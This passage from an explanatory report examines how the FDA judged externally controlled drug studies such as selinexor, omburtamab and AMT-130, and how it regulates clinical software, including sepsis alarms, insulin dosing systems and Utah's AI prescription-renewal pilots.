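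Doxecitine and doxribtimine treat thymidine kinase 2 deficiency, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, including those used for breathing. The company, UCB, pooled treated patients from a single-arm trial, two chart reviews and an expanded access programme, which supplies unapproved drugs to patients outside trials. It took untreated patients from the medical literature and another chart review. The main analysis compared survival in 78 treated and 78 untreated patients, all of whom had developed symptoms by age 12. The FDA accepted this comparison as the one adequate and well-controlled investigation the law requires and approved the combination in November 2025.

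Analysts matched patients only by the age at which symptoms began, in broad groups such as two or younger, so they could have paired a baby who fell ill at three months with one who fell ill at 23 months. But the estimated reduction in the risk of death was about 86%, which gives an E-value of about 7 under the usual conversion for common outcomes, compared with 1.46 for OVISS. A hidden difference between the groups would have to be very strong to explain the whole effect. The E-value doesn't cover mistakes in timing, which are a particular danger here because patients had to live long enough to obtain the drug.

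### Selinexor's control group shrinks from 64 to 13

Timing was the main problem with a comparison that Karyopharm submitted for selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow). The company's STORM trial had no control group and gave the drug with a steroid to patients whose cancer had resisted several other treatments. Karyopharm compared 122 trial patients with 64 patients from Flatiron, a database of US health records. Median survival was 9.5 months for the trial patients and 3.7 months for the Flatiron patients, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.41. The FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation* (2019) explains in unusual detail why the agency rejected the comparison.

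Karyopharm measured survival in both groups from the date the previous treatment failed. Trial patients had to survive until they began selinexor to be included, but database patients did not have to survive until another treatment, and more than 40% of them never received one. By the time the first trial patient died or left follow-up, at about 1.2 months, 22% of the database patients had done so. This immortal time, described earlier, made selinexor look better.

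The entry criteria made the difference larger. STORM excluded anyone expected to live less than four months. Karyopharm had cited a median survival of about three and a half months for comparable patients in ordinary care, so perhaps half of them would have been ineligible. The trial also required adequate blood counts and kidney and liver function, but the company didn't apply these requirements to the database patients. Of the database patients, 31% had no recorded activity level, and the company grouped them with the fully active ones. That made the controls look fitter than they probably were, so any adjustment for fitness would have been too small.

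Karyopharm pointed out that the trial patients had already received more treatments, a median of seven compared with five, which might suggest that they were sicker. But they had also lived with the disease for longer, 78 months on average compared with 42, and the FDA noted that people who have survived a cancer for years may have a slower form of it.

The agency asked for the comparison to start when patients began their next treatment and then applied three of the trial's entry criteria to the controls.

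| Comparison | Database patients | Trial patients | Median survival, database | Median survival, trial | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 64 | 122 | 3.7 months | 9.5 months | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.65) |
| With the new starting point | 37 | 64 | 5.2 months | 10.4 months | 0.49 (0.26 to 0.91) |
| With three entry criteria added | 13 | 64 | 12.6 months | 10.4 months | 0.63 (0.25 to 1.58) |

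In the last row, the database patients have the longer median survival, but the hazard ratio favours selinexor. With only 13 controls, neither figure is very reliable. The FDA also learned of the study only when it received the final report, so it could not check whether Karyopharm had fixed the analysis plan before seeing the results.

Although the FDA rejected this evidence, it granted selinexor accelerated approval in July 2019, for a narrower group of patients than the company had wanted (FDA, 2019). The cancer had responded in 25% of the 83 trial patients who fitted the narrower criteria. Myeloma this advanced rarely improves without treatment, so a response is easier to attribute to the drugs than longer survival is. *Xpovio's US FDA Review*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, describes the episode as a lesson in how not to submit real-world data, and links to the publication's reports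 that late data from a randomised trial helped the company avoid a refusal. In Pink Sheet's coverage of failed attempts with two other products, a lack of comparability was again the common obstacle.

### Omburtamab and the German registry

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that sometimes returns in the brain or the membranes around it. The drug company Y-mAbs sought approval for omburtamab, a radioactive antibody that doctors infuse into the fluid around the brain. At a New York hospital, 94 children received it after other treatment, and 54% of them were alive three years after the relapse. The company's control group was 79 children from a German cancer registry, 15% of whom were alive after three years.

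The FDA (2022) argued in a briefing for its outside advisers that the children in New York had received far more treatment of other kinds.

| Treatment after the relapse | Share of New York patients | Share of German controls | Median survival of those controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of surgery, radiation and chemotherapy | 100% | 100% | 9.9 months |
| Radiation and at least one of the others | 91% | 44% | 16.0 months |
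| All three | 76% | 27% | 29.8 months |

A child must survive for a while to receive all three kinds of treatment, so the last column doesn't prove that more treatment lengthens life. But whether the treatments helped or healthier children were more likely to receive them, the New York group had an advantage that didn't come from omburtamab. The FDA also noted in its slides for the meeting that the registry's data on the controls' treatment were incomplete.

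Children had to recover enough to travel to New York, and they received their first dose of omburtamab a median of 3.1 months after starting their last other type of treatment. In the German control group, 30% died within 3.1 months of the same starting point. Care had also improved over time. Controls who relapsed from late 2005 onwards, as the New York patients did, survived a median of 15.7 months, compared with 9.6 months for those who relapsed earlier. The FDA had encouraged Y-mAbs to include the older cases to enlarge the sample.

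When the agency restricted the comparison to recent patients with similar treatment and corrected the starting point, 77 New York patients and 17 controls remained, and the hazard ratio was 1.02 (0.48 to 2.16). The large difference in the original comparison could therefore have come entirely from causes other than omburtamab. The analysis doesn't show that the drug fails, because the interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the death rate.

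Tumour responses might have supported approval, as they did for selinexor, but the evidence was poor. In a second trial, Y-mAbs reported responses in 7 of 20 patients with visible disease. Later scans did not confirm three of these responses, and recent chemotherapy or radiation made it hard to attribute responses to the drug. The FDA also recorded that Y-mAbs had resubmitted its application before the company and the agency agreed on how to audit the control data. The advisers voted 16 to 0 that the company had not shown a survival benefit, and the FDA then issued a complete response letter, its formal refusal to approve an application in its present form (Ryan, *FDA issues complete response letter for omburtamab BLA for pediatric metastatic neuroblastoma*).

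### Troriluzole after a failed trial

Biohaven first tested troriluzole in a randomised trial in spinocerebellar ataxia, a group of inherited diseases that gradually destroy coordination, and the drug missed its main goal. In 2023 the FDA refused to review the application (Fierce Biotech, *FDA rejects Biohaven approval request for troriluzole, triggering R&D cost cutting*). Biohaven then compared patients who had taken the drug for three years with patients from outside the trial who had not, and reported that troriluzole slowed the disease by 50–70%. The FDA turned the drug down in November 2025 (NeurologyLive, 2025).

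Global Key Solutions' *FDA CRL*, a summary of the refusal letter, lists the defects. The two groups were not comparable enough, and the matching left out critical confounders. Much of the data was missing, and the groups were assessed at different times and by different methods. Some clinics supplied patients to both groups, which could have introduced more bias, because clinicians may put certain patients forward for a trial and may expect improvement in those they know are taking a drug. The FDA had warned Biohaven that a comparison devised after the trial, without blinding or a plan fixed beforehand, would not be enough.

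The failed trial makes the reported benefit harder to believe. A drug that slows a disease by half might miss its goal in a trial that was too short or too small. But a drug that did nothing would also fail, and it would still appear to help if the outside patients were declining faster than those in the trial. The comparison with outside patients cannot distinguish between these explanations unless the groups are alike, and the FDA did not think they were. Even so, the agency has since accepted a new submission (Alvarado, 2026, *Biohaven's previously rejected rare disease drug to get fresh FDA review*).

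### AMT-130 and a change of leadership

The latest contested case, which is still open, concerns AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The disease is an inherited, fatal brain disorder, and no treatment slows it. Surgeons deliver AMT-130 into the brain in a single operation. Some participants in the early trials had a sham operation, but many of them could have the real one after a year. For longer comparisons, the developer, uniQure, has therefore relied on patients outside the trials, drawn from Enroll-HD, a large study that follows people with the disease.

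In September 2025 uniQure reported that 12 patients on the high dose had declined more slowly over three years than matched patients outside the trial. *AMT-130 at Four Years*, published by HDBuzz, a news site written by Huntington's researchers, reports that in March 2026 the FDA seemed to back away from its earlier view of how uniQure had designed the trial and measured decline, which left the path to approval unclear. It also reports that in June the agency agreed that the same three-year data could be the main basis for an application. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) links the reversal to the departures of Makary and Prasad, the officials who had announced the single-trial policy. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the agency accepted the application for review in November 2026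 and aims to decide by 1 May 2027.

Results released after the company applied show how much depends on the controls. uniQure (2026) measured decline on a scale that combines movement, thinking and daily function.

| High-dose patients | Average change, treated | Average change, outside controls | Slowing of decline | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 patients at three years | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
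| 12 patients at four years | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |

By the fourth year, data were missing for 53% of the matched controls. uniQure found that the controls who stopped attending had been declining faster than those who stayed, which would make the remaining controls look too healthy and the therapy look too weak. When the company used an older version of the control data, the estimated slowing of decline at four years rose to 54%, with a P value of 0.041. That may be the fairer comparison, but uniQure ran it after seeing the less favourable one, and the result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only with the older data.

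Dropout among the controls also cannot explain why the treated patients' scores fell so much more in the fourth year than in the first three. Some of that drop could be due to the three patients who are included in the three-year results but have not yet reached four years. The benefit held up better on another measure, the ability to work and manage at home, with decline slowed by 61% at four years.

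The company also cites the gap between its two doses as evidence that the therapy works. At four years, patients on the low dose had declined by 1.94 points on the combined scale, about one point more than those on the high dose. But the low-dose patients also declined more than the outside controls matched to the high-dose group, who declined by 1.61 points. On the functional measure, the low-dose patients did better than those controls. This inconsistency could be due to chance, since each dose group had only 12 patients, or to differences between the controls and the trial patients that the matching missed.

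### What the guidance asks for

No statute sets out how good an external control must be, so companies look to guidance, which does not bind them or the FDA. In its briefing on omburtamab, the FDA listed four conditions that strengthen a comparison with an external control: the disease follows a predictable course, the control patients closely resemble the treated ones, other treatments that affect the outcome do not differ much between the groups, and the results show a compelling change in the disease's usual progress. Tacrolimus easily meets all four. The FDA judged that omburtamab met the first two only in part and the last two not at all.

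The FDA added procedural advice in two 2023 documents. A draft guidance on externally controlled trials, issued in February, advises companies to choose the control group and the analysis before the single-arm trial begins. The final guidance on real-world data, issued in August, tells them to discuss the protocol with the agency early, keep a record of which data they examined, and make sure the FDA can inspect individual patients' data and check them against the original charts. Karyopharm's undisclosed plan and Y-mAbs's unfinished audit would both have fallen short of this advice.

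The newest international guideline, M14, covers drug safety studies that use routine data without assigning treatment. Regulators in the International Council for Harmonisation endorsed it in September 2025. The FDA issued it as final guidance in the United States the following March, under the title *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-Interventional Studies* (2026). Although the guideline focuses on safety, the agency says its recommendations also apply to studies of effectiveness. The final version includes more on quantitative bias analysis, which estimates how much a given error or hidden confounder could change a result. Under the guideline, companies should consider such analysis both when they design a study and when they interpret it.

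In December 2025 the FDA announced that companies using real-world evidence for a device would no longer always have to submit identifiable data on individual patients, and that it would consider a similar change for drugs. This lets companies use large databases whose owners cannot release names or charts, but it also makes the evidence harder for the agency to check. If the agency had received only anonymous patient records for selinexor, it could still have repeated the comparison with different entry criteria, but it could not have traced a suspicious value back to a chart. It could have done neither with only summary results.

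The European Medicines Agency is at least as cautious about effectiveness. In a 2024 paper on single-arm trials, it treated randomised trials as the standard and favoured outcomes that would not occur without treatment, such as tumour shrinkage. Survival is a poor choice by that test because some patients live a long time without treatment. The agency commissions its own studies through DARWIN EU, a network of European health databases, mostly on the frequency of diseases and the use and safety of medicines. Biohaven (2025) withdrew its European application for troriluzole before a final decision and reserved the right to submit another.

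### Why a treatment rule would be harder to support

Nearly all of these cases compare how patients do with and without a single treatment. A handful of dosing questions on the FDA's list, such as those about acetylcysteine's infusion bags and lacosamide's loading dose, come closest to treatment rules, but neither of those regimens changes with the patient's response. So there is almost no precedent for using records as the main evidence for approving an adaptive rule.

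The accepted cases would be a weak precedent anyway, because external controls work best when the effect is large, and using existing drugs better usually brings only a small gain. Correcting the selinexor comparison raised its hazard ratio from 0.41 to 0.63, or by about 50%. Correcting a proportionally equal error in OVISS would raise its odds ratio from 0.81 to about 1.25, turning an apparent benefit into apparent harm. Records of untreated patients also don't help evaluate such a treatment rule, because the alternatives are other ways of using the same drugs. Analysts need patients whose doctors chose differently at each decision, and comparing those patients introduces confounding.

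When a treatment rule is learned from hospital charts, the patients on both sides of the comparison come from the same records, so analysts can more easily compare people treated in the same years, at the same hospitals and with the same measurements. This would avoid several of the defects that caused the omburtamab and troriluzole applications to fail, but the doctors' unrecorded reasons for their treatment choices would remain a problem.

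### Should the standard be looser?

Companies and patients' groups have a serious case for more flexibility. Some diseases are so rare that a conventional trial would take many years to recruit enough patients, and people who are losing the ability to walk or speak cannot wait that long. A long randomised trial of AMT-130 would have to give some people a sham brain operation and leave them untreated while their disease advanced. Biohaven complained that its refusal letter cited "issues that can be inherent to real-world evidence and external control studies". The FDA has approved drugs on the basis of such studies, so its objection must be to how far these weaknesses could have distorted a particular result. If the lack of randomisation were enough to justify refusal, no such study could succeed, and Congress would have to make that rule explicit.

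The first argument for a stricter standard is the size of the errors. In both comparisons that the FDA reworked, a large survival benefit lost statistical significance after reasonable corrections, and none of the corrected analyses could show whether the drug lengthened life. Companies also choose which records to use, when to start follow-up and whom to exclude. If they make these choices after seeing the results, even honest analysts will tend to settle on a favourable version. AMT-130 raises a different concern, because the FDA reversed its position on the same three-year data within a few months. Reasonable people can disagree about data from 12 patients, but a company planning a study needs to know what evidence will count, and patients need some assurance that a decision does not depend on who runs the agency.

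Specifying the control group and the analysis in advance takes little work and causes little delay, so there is no good reason to relax that requirement for future studies. Emapalumab is an exception, because the FDA itself asked for a control group after the trial had narrowly missed its threshold. The request was defensible because patients were very unlikely to recover completely without effective treatment. That reasoning would not apply to a disease whose progress varies widely between patients.

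How large and certain an effect must be should depend partly on whether a mistake can be undone. Patients can stop taking troriluzole if a later trial shows no benefit, but they cannot reverse AMT-130. Five people in AMT-130's trials had serious inflammation of the nervous system related to the treatment, though all recovered. uniQure is seeking accelerated approval, which requires a further study to confirm the benefit. If the FDA approves the therapy next year, the company will have to recruit for that study while patients can get the treatment without joining it.

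## Software that advises on or carries out treatment

A company that sells a treatment rule without a new drug usually sells it as software, which faces the standards for devices, looser than those for drugs. Some programs only raise an alarm, others recommend a dose, and a few give the treatment themselves. The evidence regulators have required has depended at least as much on which law applied and how soon anyone could measure the result as on how much of the decision the software makes.

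### A sepsis alarm that missed its target

On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis alarm from Bayesian Health, a spin-off from Johns Hopkins University. The program uses 115 items from a hospital's electronic records, including vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and requests for specialist advice. It flags adults who seem likely to have sepsis or to develop it within 24 hours. It does not recommend treatment, and clinicians are not supposed to rely on the flag alone.

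The company's summary of its evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, describes a test on records of 7,732 past encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four hospitals. A computer first set aside encounters with no sign of infection and organ damage. Physicians reviewed the rest, decided who had had sepsis and when it began, and checked a sample of those set aside.

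| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 |

The alarm caught 79.4% of the encounters with sepsis (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%) and stayed silent in 89.5% of the others. The company had decided in advance that the lower end of the interval for each figure should exceed 80%. To meet that target, the alarm would have had to catch about 85% of the encounters with sepsis.

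The FDA cleared the new device anyway, after considering its performance as a whole. Only 221 of its 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct, and one patient could trigger several flags. The predicate, an earlier AI program called Sepsis ImmunoScore, assesses patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. Sepsis is more common among those patients, so an equally accurate program would raise fewer false alarms. Given this difference, the FDA accepted that the new device's flags performed equivalently to the predicate.

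The allowance is statistically fair, but nurses would still see between seven and eight false flags for each correct one. The case also shows how much a device can differ from its predicate. The FDA found the new alarm substantially equivalent to Sepsis ImmunoScore, although ImmunoScore makes one prediction from up to 22 inputs after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, while the alarm continuously monitors adult patients whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

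A flag counted as correct if it appeared between 24 hours before and 24 hours after sepsis began. The summary does not report how many flags came before a clinician suspected sepsis, although early warning is the device's main selling point. Some inputs, such as medicines and requests for specialist advice, record decisions doctors had already made.

### What the 18% finding compares

CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cited a 2022 study of more than 764,000 encounters at five hospitals. Sepsis patients in that study were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on alerts from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system that Bayesian Health commercialised. The company's summary for the FDA includes only the accuracy test, with no claim about mortality.

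The mortality analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Healthcare Dive describes the comparison group as patients whose alerts clinicians did not confirm in that time. The software had therefore flagged the patients in both groups, so the study compares faster with slower responses to an alert and has no group treated without the software.

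Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm quickly. In the invented example below, a quick response does not affect anyone's chance of survival, but clinicians recognise typical cases of sepsis sooner than unusual ones.

| Patients with an alert | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths | Confirmed later or never | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sepsis (600) | 480 | 48 (10%) | 120 | 12 (10%) |
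| Unusual sepsis (400) | 120 | 30 (25%) | 280 | 70 (25%) |
| All (1,000) | 600 | 78 (13%) | 400 | 82 (20.5%) |

Patients with quick confirmation appear to have a 37% lower risk of death. The TREWS researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, which removes some of this distortion, but the records may contain little evidence of a puzzling presentation or a short-staffed ward. The E-value for their result is about 1.8, or 1.4 for the confidence limit nearest to no effect. These values are only slightly more reassuring than those for OVISS, the study of vasopressin timing. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians responded fastest to the patients closest to death.

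Prompt treatment of sepsis probably saves lives, and an alarm that leads to earlier treatment could too. But medical journals sometimes overstate the evidence for such alarms. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the TREWS study as a prospective multisite trial that showed reduced mortality, although nobody randomised the clinicians' responses. A comparison with earlier years would not isolate the software's effect either, because *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital that already had a simpler sepsis alert before it installed TREWS.

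Randomising wards or patients to visible or hidden alerts would answer the question. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found 11 studies of machine-learned sepsis alerts. Three of them measured results in actual care, and one was randomised. In the randomised trial, at a hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the control group.

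### Epic's model outside the developer's data

An earlier sepsis alarm shows why an outside test matters. Epic, whose record system many US hospitals use, supplied a sepsis model that hospitals switched on without FDA clearance. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

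When alarms are again counted by encounter rather than by flag, 19% of the Bayesian device's alarms were correct, even though sepsis was less than half as common in its test as in the Michigan study. This comparison favours the newer device, but it is rough because the two studies defined sepsis and timed alerts differently.

Epic's model could look better than it was partly because it had picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that, in a later evaluation, the model's accuracy was 87% overall, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. These figures also appear to be AUROCs, in which case the last is barely better than guessing. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

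A policy learned from treatment records may appear to anticipate doctors' decisions when it is only reproducing them. This can happen if its inputs include a test that doctors order only when they have decided to treat. Testers can catch the problem by excluding data recorded after the point when the advice would have been useful.

### Treatment advice that needs no review

The FDA regulates sepsis alarms as devices but does not review much of the software that recommends treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted programs that meet four criteria, and in January 2026 the agency relaxed its reading of those criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026). The examples below come from *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, and from a transcript of the guidance in *2026 FDA Guidance* (Innolitics,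 2026).

| The software must | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse images, signals or patterns | One glucose result from a laboratory | Readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Use accepted medical information | Symptoms, test results and guidelines | Genetic data with no established relevance |
| Support a health professional's decision without directing it | A ranked list of treatments | One specific treatment |
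| Let the professional check the basis for the advice | A care plan for chronic back pain | A care plan for back pain after an accident, when there may be no time to check |

The main change concerns the third criterion. A program that recommends only one treatment still fails it, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Another is software that drafts a treatment plan, possibly including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment.

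The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. According to the National Law Review, the agency had defended some of the stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them.

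Software that applied OVISS or the AI Clinician's policy would almost certainly remain a device, because it would guide urgent decisions about patients in intensive care. A rule for choosing between two antidepressants, learned from ordinary health records, might well qualify for the exemption, because the choice is rarely urgent, the inputs are familiar, and a doctor makes the final decision. The developer would itself decide whether the program met the criteria and would not have to send the FDA any evidence.

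The fourth criterion is supposed to protect patients in such cases. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the program, which data they used and how it performed in clinical validation. A doctor can use such a description to check advice drawn from a guideline, but cannot tell from it whether prescribers' unrecorded reasons distorted a rule learned from, say, 50,000 patient records. The FDA could perhaps object under the second criterion, arguing that a new pattern found in records is not yet accepted medical information, but it is unclear whether it would.

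The third criterion also depends on how a program displays its advice. A model can pass if it shows three ranked doses but would fail if it showed only its first choice. There is little reason to think showing a list is safer, since physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues did no better with two or three options than with a single recommendation.

### Insulin, from advice to automatic delivery

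Software that doses insulin from continuous glucose readings cannot use the exemption, because the FDA counts those readings as a pattern. DreaMed Advisor Pro, the first of its type, analyses glucose and pump data from people with type 1 diabetes and recommends new pump settings, which a clinician reviews. The FDA authorised it in 2018 through the De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate. A De Novo decision creates a new category of device, and the FDA sets requirements called special controls for every device in it.

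The special controls for insulin adjustment software require the developer to state how much data the program needs and how it arrives at its recommendations, justify the accuracy required of the glucose monitor, and show that users understand the advice. The developer must also have a strategy for preventing dosing errors and limiting the harm from any that remain. Software in this category may not deliver insulin automatically.

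Automated systems fall under separate rules. Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised in 2019, runs on an insulin pump. Every few minutes it reads a glucose sensor, predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. Users still have to enter their meals. The d-Nav system, cleared the same year for people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin, is between the other two in autonomy. It tells patients what dose to take and adjusts it over time without a clinician approving every change. All three systems have been tested in six-month randomised trials.

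| | Advisor Pro | d-Nav | Control-IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the dose | Clinician | Patient | Pump |
| People in the trial | 108 | 181 | 168 |
| Comparison | Specialist physicians set the doses | Support from clinicians without d-Nav | Pump and sensor without automatic control |
| Result with the software | Glucose in range 50% of the time | HbA1c fell by 1.0 point | Glucose in range 71% of the time |
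| Result without it | 52% | 0.3 points | 59% |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Unlike the studies of TREWS, the AI Clinician and OVISS, the three trials compared care with and without the software. Such trials were feasible because glucose responds within hours, so a trial of fewer than 200 people could detect a difference. Earlier trials had also shown that better glucose control prevents eye, kidney and nerve damage in type 1 diabetes. HbA1c is a less dependable marker in type 2 diabetes. In 2008 the ACCORD trial stopped its intensive treatment because more patients died when doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6%. Patients using d-Nav ended at about 7.7%, well above that level.

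The FDA sometimes authorised these systems without waiting for a randomised trial. It authorised Advisor Pro two years before the results in the table appeared. In 2016 it approved the first system to raise and lower background insulin automatically, after a three-month study of about 120 people that had no randomised control group. In 2008 it had already accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of such systems, whereas no simulator of sepsis has comparable support.

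Research on Advisor Pro also showed that doctors often disagree about insulin pump settings. In a study published in 2018, 26 physicians reviewed data from the same 15 patients and recommended changes. Any two physicians agreed less than half the time on whether to raise, lower or keep a setting, and they recommended opposite changes about one time in ten. The software agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. This suggested that it advised much as a typical specialist would, but only the randomised trial showed that patients did about as well with its advice as with specialists' advice.

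### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Since January 2026, a chatbot made by Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for people in Utah. Renewal is a simple treatment rule that either continues the drug or refers the patient to a doctor. The chatbot checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, new illnesses and overdue tests. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

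A Utah law lets officials waive rules for companies that want to test AI. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state will not enforce its licensing rules against the company for using AI to renew prescriptions, or against physicians merely for allowing their names to be used on those prescriptions. Patients keep the right to sue.

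Doctronic's proposal cited a test on 500 past urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The test also involved a different task, since assessing a sore throat is unlike assessing someone who has taken a heart drug for ten years and may have developed kidney disease.

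Most of the evidence was to come from the pilot itself. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review each renewal afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. If physicians found no dangerous renewals in the first phase, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The approved list has 191 drugs, so the first phase averages little more than one patient per drug. The list includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that raised mortality among heart-attack survivors in a randomised trial.

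The agreement lists measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no targets for them. Bayesian Health, by contrast, had a published target. The measures include patient satisfaction and speed but no health outcomes, although Doctronic must report any harm it learns of and plans to review outcomes annually.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. That figure is biased in the AI's favor because only disagreements went to a second reviewer, who could raise the agreement rate but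 not lower it. The physicians worked for Doctronic and reviewed the AI's decisions rather than making their own independently. The state has begun an independent review.

Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and one of the founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That may be reasonable, but a mistaken approval could cause a bleed, which is worse than the unnecessary conversation with a doctor that follows a mistaken refusal. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case.

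The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase only, since the pilot is meant to remove that approval. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

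Another open question is how much patient information the AI needs. It relies on the prescription database and the patient's own answers, so it may not have the results of a recent kidney test. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require access to patients' health records.

Doctronic's executives regard the service as medical practice, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that some experts think the FDA should oversee it, and that the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The exemption for decision support would not apply to the service once renewals become automatic, because it covers only advice to health professionals.

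Utah has since gone further. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that an AI from the company Nolla Health may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Starting a drug is a harder decision than renewing one, because the program has to settle on a diagnosis and choose among treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists two other new pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service and provides for outside auditors to receive data for statistical validation.

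Doctronic's chatbot may soon act with less supervision than Advisor Pro, but no trial has compared its patients with others. The state argues that prescription renewals are routine and that many Utahns struggle to see a doctor, so delay also does harm. A trial could test that argument by randomising people who request a renewal to the chatbot or the usual process and counting missed doses, hospital visits and drug interactions.

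### Changes after clearance

Doctronic proposes to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Its proposal does not require a retrained version to go back to the first phase, so patients could start using a different version from the one physicians had just checked.

The FDA has a more formal system for changes to devices. A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has let companies get future changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, the company's plan for an AI device describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and assesses the risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails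 the tests in the plan, the company cannot release it under that authorisation.

Such a plan could allow a developer to retrain a sepsis alarm every year, provided each version caught a stated share of cases in a fresh set of records. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, Bayesian Health has no authorised plan, so it must assess every change under the ordinary rules.

A treatment policy would be harder to fit into a plan because it is harder to test. Physicians can judge from a patient's chart whether the patient had sepsis, so each new version of an alarm can be checked against their judgment, but no chart shows what would have happened under a different dose. The company would have to rely on off-policy evaluation, with all its assumptions, or run another trial. A workable plan might allow doses to differ by up to 10% from those already tested and require a randomised comparison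 before each release.

The FDA's guidance does not rule out automatic updates. But a policy that revised itself every night would replace each version before anyone could learn how patients had fared under it. The company would have to show that every version the learning process could produce was safe, which is feasible only if hard limits keep doses within a range that patients are known to tolerate. Systems like d-Nav avoid this problem because they use a fixed rule to adjust a patient's dose as new readings arrive, so a trial of the rule remains valid.

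### Recalls, and monitoring software that works

Some failures are discovered only after a device is on sale. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

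That pattern is a good reason to test devices on patients first, but it does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Large companies accounted for most of the recalls, perhaps because their devices have more users to notice faults. A device that nobody checks may never be recalled. The count also could not include Epic's sepsis model, because it had no clearance.

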